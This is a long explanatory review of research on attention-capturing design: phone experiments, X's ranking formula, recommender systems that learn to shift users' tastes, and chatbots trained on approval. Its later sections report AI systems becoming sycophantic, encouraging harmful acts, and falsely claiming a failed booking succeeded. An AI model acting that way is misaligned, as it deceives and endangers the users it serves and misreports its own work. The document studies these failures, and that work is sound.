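Switching notifications off seems to have little effect, at least at first. In a randomised trial with 205 participants, automatic logs showed that a week without notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them. Participants also felt no more in control and no less distracted. Perhaps they had already learned to check without a prompt. If so, notifications matter most while the habit is forming, and a week may be too short for the habit to fade.

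People keep checking apps partly because they don't know what they will find. When a user pulls down on the screen to refresh, there is usually nothing interesting, but sometimes there is a message or a good photograph. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that rewards on an unpredictable schedule reinforce behaviour especially strongly, which is why several of the papers in the review compare feeds to slot machines. A feed is less predictable than an email inbox because the quality of the reward varies as well as its timing, and the ranking algorithm influences both. The comparison with slot machines is still an analogy. To test it, researchers would have to show people the same posts and vary only how predictably the good ones arrived.

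Streaks add the threat of a loss. Snapchat shows two friends how many consecutive days they have exchanged messages, and resets the count to zero if they miss a day. Keeping the streak gives them another reason to message besides wanting to talk, and the longer it lasts, the more painful it is to lose. Monge Roffarello and colleagues call this "playing by appointment", after games such as FarmVille, where crops lose their value if players stay away too long. A related pattern, "grinding", makes people repeat a dull task many times to earn a level or a badge.

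A streak makes skipping a day an immediate loss, which present bias leads people to weigh more heavily than later consequences. This can help someone keep learning vocabulary, which benefits her only later, but it can just as easily keep her on an app she would like to use less. Chatbots can apply similar pressure in words. Chen and Hiniker (2026) found this in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of companion chatbots that coax users to keep talking.

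### How much use people would rather do without

Total time on an app doesn't measure attention capture, because people also stay for things they enjoy. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to separate the two with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, one to measure habit and one to measure self-control.

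The first treatment was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which participants reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is consistent with the apps being habit-forming, meaning that using them today makes people want them more tomorrow.

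Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting back early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Yet in those weeks they cut back only 12% as much as the economists' model predicted for people who took full account of their habits.

In the second treatment, participants could set a daily time limit for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. They were not paid to use the limits. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% of the group kept limits that restricted their use until the final weeks. Someone who always did what she had planned would not need such a limit. In the example of present bias, a user who would decline in advance, when she compares 7 with 8.4, can set a limit that binds her later, when she compares 10 with 8.4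 and would accept.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a mathematical model. If people scroll less today, their habit is weaker tomorrow, so the reductions build on one another. They estimated that removing self-control problems would reduce long-run use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the total. Researchers often cite this figure, but less than half of the 48 minutes comes directly from the effect of the limits. The rest depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried made the estimate larger, as did adjusting the sample to better match the American population.

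The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and left out TikTok, so the figure could be different now. It also doesn't separate the effect of the interface from other causes of the problem. People overeat and put off exercise without an interface encouraging them, and a finite list of friends' posts without notifications would still tempt some of them. If the model is right, the 31% is better treated as an upper bound on how much redesigning these features could reduce this group's use.

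Individuals differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A rule that cut everyone's daily use by 48 minutes would take away time the first group wanted and leave the second group with more than half of its excess use.

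### What time limits achieve

A time limit is a commitment device, a way for people to restrict their own later choices. Users who can't lift a limit when they really need the app may give up on limits altogether, but a limit they can lift with one tap hardly restrains them. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, the tools that come with most phones, generally let users override a limit immediately.

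Some participants in the experiment had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a limit, while others could extend it at once or not at all. In the example of present bias, a delay might help because the pleasure of scrolling lies in the future during the wait, so it counts for 7 instead of 10 and no longer outweighs the drawbacks, which count for 8.4. Someone who urgently needs to answer a message can still get back in. The delay works only if temptation fades within minutes, and it is still unclear how long it should be.

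Most platforms already let people set limits, but few people do, so offering limits is not enough. The surveys in the experiment guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal amount of use, and Allcott and colleagues think the tool would have had less effect without that guidance. Limits also help only people who realise they need them. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, although only by about 6 minutes a day.

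Both treatments reduced participants' reports of losing sleep to their phones, using them longer than intended and having trouble putting them down. The effects on wellbeing were smaller. The bonus raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because participants could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, anxiety or depression.

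Gains may also fade once the restriction ends. In another trial, students limited their phone use to two hours a day for three weeks, and their sleep and depressive symptoms improved. Afterwards, their screen time returned to its original level, according to the German magazine sportärztezeitung. The lasting effect of the bonus also shrank, from 19 minutes to 12.

### What happens when people stop altogether

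In deactivation experiments, people give up a whole service for a few weeks. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), compared people who left for the six weeks before the 2020 American election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An effect of 0.06 means that about 52% of the people who stayed away would feel better than the average person who came back, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

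The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram from women under 25. Northeastern Global News notes that more people dropped out of one group than the other, and that the results might differ outside an election season. According to PsyPost, a review that combined many such trials found that giving up social media had no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

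Blocking the internet on people's phones seems to do more than having them give up only Facebook. One likely reason is that people who give up only Facebook can open another app instead. In a two-week trial of the internet block, participants roughly halved their screen time to about two and a half hours a day, and Georgetown University reports that their mental health improved by more than antidepressants typically achieve in clinical trials. That comparison favors the internet block, because drug trials subtract the improvement that patients show on a placebo, and there is no placebo for losing internet access.

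Small effects in trials that ask people to quit social media do not settle whether it has harmed a generation of teenagers. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that the trials test quitting for a few weeks, while the worry is about joining and staying for years. A girl who has learned over two years to compare herself with influencers may still do so after three weeks offline. The trials also remove one person at a time. Her friends are all still on the app, so she may miss their plans, and the app may still shape her social life. Felton takes no position on whether the worry is justified, but recommends trials that randomise whole groups, which could show what happens when friends leave together.

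The first large experiment of this kind on chatbots suggests that they may affect people in another way, by making them lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. There was no measurable change in their emotional state or the time they spent working.

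Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. If this is the main reason they benefited, the chatbot had been replacing small interactions with other people rather than holding users' attention for hours. Consistent with this explanation, people who normally spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more than lighter users, although people who had had their accounts longer did. But 42% of the answers about social life during the break described little or no change.

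Two weeks after the break, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely and said they were using AI less. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was not statistically significant. The study therefore provides weaker evidence of habit than the bonus experiment, where a phone app recorded the lasting reduction.

### Whether to call it addiction

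Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of making addictive products, but DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, does not list social media addiction. It does list gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists gaming disorder. To be diagnosed with gaming disorder, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continued despite the harm, typically for a year. Economists use "addictive" in a much milder sense, for habit-forming products that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

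Critics of the word "addiction" object that it makes an illness out of habit or enjoyment. By some checklists, nearly everyone has symptoms. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction". The most common was checking the phone on waking, which many people do because it is their alarm clock. A habit can also be worth having, as when someone uses an app more because she has learned to find good things on it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to them.

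There is a similar dispute about chatbots, where critics say there is too little evidence that heavy use damages people's lives. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) respond with 334 Reddit entries that describe symptoms such as relapse and conflict with the rest of the writers' lives. Because the researchers searched for people who already thought they might be addicted, the entries show that some people have this experience but not how common it is.

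The best reply to the critics is that people do not usually pay to have less of something they simply enjoy. Participants in the 2020 experiment gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, and about 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. This suggests that they did not simply enjoy all their use, though it does not show that they were ill. The demand was also modest, at 20 cents a day, and about 42% of participants wanted no change at all. The economists' evidence does not depend on participants being addicted, and "overuse" describes most of them better than "addiction" does.

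Some people who want less social media may not have a self-control problem. Deseret News (2026), citing the World Happiness Report, reports that most of a sample of American college students wished the platforms did not exist and used them because others did. Such a student could have perfect self-control and still log in every day because leaving on her own would cut her off from her friends, so a time limit would not help her.

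The 2026 brief suggests judging a single feature by asking whether users would choose in advance to go without it. By that standard, autoplay is a convenience for about half of the Netflix viewers who tried going without it and a nuisance for about a third. The default matters a great deal when opinion is this divided. Netflix turns autoplay on for everyone. At the time of the study, viewers could turn it off only through the account settings in a web browser, although 92% of the participants usually watched on a television.

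## Ranking systems that learn from engagement

How long people stay on a feed also depends on what the recommender system shows them. Because the system learns from what people do, it can serve them badly when they act against their own wishes. Its recommendations can also change those wishes, and a system that plans far enough ahead may increase engagement by changing them.

### How X scores a post

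In March 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish its ranking formula. On 13 August 2026 it released a much fuller version that included the weights it was using, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, a model makes about sixty predictions for every post that might appear in a user's feed. These include how likely she is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. X says the model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and is based on its own chatbot, Grok. The software then multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results, as in the simpler example of clicks and comments.

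In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities for one user.

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% × 0.5 = 0.100 | 5% × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% × 5 = 0.025 | 4% × 5 = 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% × 20 = 0.020 | 0.5% × 20 = 0.100 |
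| Report | −234 | 0.01% × −234 = −0.023 | 0.05% × −234 = −0.117 |
| Total | | 0.122 | 0.208 |

The political argument ranks higher than the photo, even though she is four times as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to report the argument.

The weights apply to the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not to the number of likes or reports a post has received. After the release, many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the total without a very large weight. X also adjusts the total afterwards. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post by someone the user doesn't follow keeps 75%.

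The weights change often. In the version that Twitter first published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, so a reply counted 54 times as much as a like, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much. Mick, who read each release for *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72 by December. Rewarding replies had given people a reason to write posts only to get them, and by then X had started to label such posts. According to X's description, predicted replies to these posts no longer count, though Mick could not confirm that the change was live.

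The published formula shows what a company counts as engagement, but not which kinds of posts benefit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that which posts benefit depends on the patterns the models have learned from users' behaviour, and on how users and the algorithm respond to each other over time. Outsiders have to study those effects with experiments.

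### When more engagement leaves the user worse off

A platform that learns only from behaviour can make its users worse off even if it wants to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take them away. The host could more safely refill a bowl of salad, because people rarely eat salad while wishing they could stop.

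Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, and can leave whenever the impulsive self loses interest. The researchers treat the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants.

Four quantities determine how a session goes. Each item is worth *v* on average to the user while she is still interested, and *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Kleinberg and colleagues use "moreishness" for *p*, the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self.

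On average, she gets something out of the first 1/(1 − *q*) items, each of which leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W*. Adding the two parts together gives:

- Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, and nothing hooks her impulsive self. She looks at 10 items and gains 5 units. The platform then tries two changes, one that keeps her interested for longer and one that makes the items more moreish.

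| | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |

Sessions grow from 10 items to 14 in both cases, so both changes would pass an A/B test that measured session length. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions reach 15 items when *p* is five sixths, and her net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point she expects to lose by opening the app, so she stops using it. In this example, engagement peaks when she gains nothing from the feed, and the platform's only warning is the sudden loss of a heavy user.

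Moreish content isn't always bad for users in this model. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, increasing *p* helps users at first and harms them only later. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go. Participants in the 2020 phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues slightly underestimated their future use, so real users might keep opening an app for some time after it stops being worthwhile.

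### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with engagement-based ranking than with posts in chronological order. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people also preferred the tweets that the ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

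Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

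The audit found that engagement and stated preference roughly agreed about tweets in general but disagreed about political ones, so it doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. Some may also have been reluctant to admit, even in a survey, that they enjoy political fights.

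### A system that plans ahead

The model and the audit both treat a user's tastes as fixed. Suppose a service can show her one of two items. She would spend 10 minutes a day on item A. She would spend only 8 minutes on item B the first day, but she would develop a taste for it and spend 14 minutes a day on it after that.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 minutes |
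| Item B | 8 | 14 | 14 | 36 minutes |

A system that maximizes minutes one day at a time picks A, because 10 is more than 8. Her taste doesn't change, so it picks A again the next day and never gets the 14 minutes. A system that maximizes the total over all three days picks B, because 36 is more than 30. It would still pick B if each day counted half as much as the day before, since B would then be worth 18.5 and A 17.5.

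These numbers don't show whether the change is good for her. Item B could be an astronomy lecture series that becomes absorbing once she knows the basics, or a conspiracy channel that teaches her to distrust everyone else. The system can learn to rank B higher just from data in which people who saw it early stayed longer later, without any concept of taste or persuasion.

Engineers can use reinforcement learning to build a system that plans ahead, training it to maximise total reward over many steps instead of the immediate reaction. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a growing trend and cites work at YouTube and Meta.

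### Causal influence diagrams and user tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show where this incentive comes from. In these diagrams, a square is a decision, a diamond is a reward and a circle is anything else that matters, such as the user's recorded clicks. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dashed arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it makes that decision.

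The diagram of a feed contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- Recommendation → recorded reaction → reward
- Recommendation → the user's tastes → later reactions → later reward

The system can earn its reward by finding something the user already likes (the upper path), as its designers intended, or by changing what she likes (the lower path).

Her tastes need their own circle because the system's records don't fully capture them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read the next article, which is about federal politics.

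A circle in the diagram that lies on a path from a decision to a reward has an "instrumental control incentive", meaning the system can affect its reward by affecting whatever the circle stands for. Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" learnable if some change in the user's tastes would raise the expected reward. A system that could learn to tamper might never do so. To decide whether it does, they compare what it recommends with what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on tastes.

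The three-day system meets this definition because it chooses B only for B's effect on the user's taste. If B had no such effect, it would hold her attention for 8 minutes a day, 24 in all, and the system would choose A. The definition is more precise than the "intent" axis of manipulation that Carroll later proposed with other colleagues, but it classifies the astronomy lectures and the conspiracy channel the same way.

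Engineers can't easily prevent a ranking system from learning to change users' tastes. If they stop recording how users react, the system has nothing to learn from. They could instead reward it according to a model of the user's original tastes, but then someone who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed based on her old interests.

### Tampering in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard reinforcement learning method would learn to tamper with simulated users. The method recommended 30 articles in a row to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation assumed, based on research into polarisation, that seeing articles from the opposing side gradually makes people more attached to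 their own.

The system first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

The algorithm had therefore learned to increase its reward by changing users, although nobody had instructed it to. But the programmers had built that opportunity into the simulation, and real users may not react so predictably. Tampering also brought little more reward than a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best. Even so, the system learned the tampering strategy again each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

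Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect such changes before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how the new system would change people's tastes. They then compared the predicted tastes with those users started with and those they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that planned ahead earned an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice. When the same recommendations were valued by users' original tastes, the scores fell to −0.08 and 1.99. Almost all the apparent value of the planning system's recommendations depended on the system first changing users' tastes. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, so preventing a recommender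 from planning ahead doesn't stop it from influencing users.

Carroll and colleagues then added the two reference points to the training objective. The planning system's score, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. They call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. When they trained the system on their learned model of users, which is closer to what a company could do in practice, engagement fell by about 14%. Their method would also penalise a feed for introducing someone to philosophy if she would never have come across it at random.

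They designed the simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive to change people, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. The diagrams show that the incentive exists, and the simulations show that an algorithm can learn to act on it, but neither shows that any real feed does. The same incentive can arise when developers train language models on user approval.

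### Experiments on political beliefs

Real feeds may change people's beliefs whether or not that helps the algorithm meet its objective. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. In a related experiment, reshared posts spread political news but had no detectable effect on opinions.

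Critics have questioned how much these results show, partly because Meta took part in the research. Companies can also change their algorithms during an experiment without telling anyone, although this is a problem for independent studies too. Milli and colleagues argue that if ranking rewards angry posts, people will write more of them, and those posts will also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the feeds of individual users can't detect this effect.

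In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) raised the further objection that the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already changed people's views or habits, switching it off might not change them back. In the summer of 2023, without X's participation, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the users had previously been on the chronological feed, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

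Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). People who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change measurably. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved.

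Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views. About 3,800 people took part in this test, three times as many as in the test of switching it on, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear, and liberal posts 3% more likely. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already be following such accounts, and would still see their posts after turning it off. People who deactivate their own accounts no longer see those posts, which may be why leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

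This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. People who dislike having an algorithm choose what they see might also react differently to an algorithmic feed.

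Another experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day study of 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved these posts up or down the feed without removing any. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern Global News.

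These results are more compatible than they appear, because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and left the rest of the feed mostly unchanged. Switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed changes the amount of hostility, news, entertainment and activism at once, and some of these changes may offset one another. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet, and that reaction may fade long before a survey seven weeks later. Opinions about a current investigation are probably also easier to change than party loyalty.

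Platforms and periods also differ. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, so it shifted opinion in one direction. An algorithm that promoted hostile posts from both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged.

The X experiment comes closest to showing the lower path in the diagram, because recommendations changed whom people followed and therefore what they saw later. This doesn't show that the algorithm promoted activists because of that later effect. The algorithm may have promoted them because their posts attracted more replies on the day.

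### Ranking by stated preference

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and partisan than Twitter's selection and contained less hostility between the parties.

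Most of the improvement came from showing the reader fewer tweets from her political opponents. The new selection also had fewer attacks on her own party, but it had about as many attacks on her opponents as before, and it didn't measurably improve how she felt about them. When people can choose, many seem to want less hostility towards their own side rather than less hostility overall.

Milli and colleagues found a partial solution. Tweets could receive only three scores, so many tied, and the original version broke ties at random. Breaking them in favor of tweets without hostility made the selection much less hostile, without showing people more from their own side. But someone has to decide that hostility is bad even where users don't object to it, so the ranking no longer depends on users' preferences alone. The test also used a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's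 algorithm. A platform with millions to choose from might find polite posts by political opponents that people would be glad to read.

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks. They can train a model to predict what users would say about posts they haven't rated, or give more weight to signals that users send deliberately, as X does with "not interested". Without such a signal, a user has to change her feed by refusing things she would enjoy in the moment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how often she has to refuse. If one kind of video usually holds her for 20 minutes and another for 5, an algorithm that maximises her time will favour the first kind until she accepts it less than a quarter as often as the second. She has to keep resisting the impulse that made her want a different feed, and changing the feed is harder still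 if many other users really do enjoy the first kind.

Direct controls would spare her most of this work. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. Tools like this help people who already know what they want to change, but many others may never use the settings, as with time limits on phones.

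Asking people what they want also can't reveal whether the feed has changed their preferences. By the third day, the user who has acquired a taste for item B might sincerely say she prefers it, so a ranking by stated preference would keep showing it to her. To notice the change, the service would have to ask her before it recommended B and compare her answers. It would still have to find out whether she was glad to have changed.

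## Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery. One result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A chatbot can write flattery to fit one user's message, whereas a feed that learns from engagement can only select flattering posts that other people have written.

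### How training makes approved replies more likely

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure colds, which is false. Before training on feedback, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. When people compare one reply of each kind, 60% prefer the one that agrees.

The developer first turns these preferences into scores. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. The odds here are 60/40, or 1.5, so the agreeing reply scores 0.41 higher.

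Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty for differing too much from the original model limits the change. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, where β measures how strongly training favors high scores. If β is 1, the chatbot agrees 39% of the time after training. If β is 5, it agrees 77% of the time, although only 60% of people preferred agreement.

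In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this model to work out when training increases sycophancy. Gentle training increases it if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Strong training can increase it even if corrections score higher on average, as long as a few agreeing replies have exceptionally high scores. If the chatbot had agreed about antibiotics only 1% of the time before training, training with β at 5 would have raised that to 7%, so a model that almost always corrects the user before training has some protection.

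A company can get the same effect without changing the model. Suppose the original chatbot drafts four replies and the software shows the user only the one with the highest score. In 76% of cases, at least one of the four drafts will agree with the user. If agreeing drafts always score higher, the user will see one in all of those cases.

### Why approval is an imperfect target

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade replies for validation in three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the public voting site Chatbot Arena, the more validating reply won about 59% of the comparisons where the replies differed in how validating they were, close to the figure in the antibiotics example. In the third collection, Community Alignment, it won only about 52%.

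Much of this preference is harmless, because a chatbot should agree with users who are right. It is troubling when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one. For unfounded claims about morals and relationships, the difference was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment.

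The comparison is imperfect because the collections contain different conversations, but they also put people in different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who judge replies for themselves, much as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to compare replies for a study of differing values. A company that relies on its own users' clicks may therefore get a more flattering chatbot than a company that pays a varied panel.

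Approval also has weaknesses unrelated to vanity. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people judge a reply before they see its consequences. Someone who hears that her business plan is excellent can click the thumbs-up within seconds, but the business may take a year to fail. Users also can't see everything the system did. If a chatbot falsely says that it has booked a flight, the user may thank it before finding out.

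Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen versions of small open models, from before and after the later stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further if a professor made it than if an unreliable stranger did. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model that had gone through later training gave way to such objections more often than its original version. Those later stages include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so approval may be only part of the cause.

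### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether training on approval could produce something worse than flattery. Their group included Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who had earlier simulated recommender systems that change their users' tastes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

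1. The model talks with many simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rates the model's replies.
3. The software labels the best-rated conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated "thumbs down".
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The researchers stopped training when user satisfaction no longer rose. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than methods that need people to compare two replies to the same message. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and covered four settings.

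| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Supporting the wish | To encourage the user, even to violence or theft |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good time after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
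| Politics: a user's question reveals an opinion | Sharing the opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

At first, the model behaved almost entirely well in therapy conversations and booking tasks, but it had some trouble with advice on actions and agreed too readily with political opinions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The model had no instruction to look for such replies. It varied its replies at random, and the feedback reinforced whichever variations users liked. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

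### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement to do harm. Real people often value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", still rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's input didn't include the user's group, but it included a short description, which might suggest that the user was independent or that she relied heavily on the chatbot and was easily convinced.

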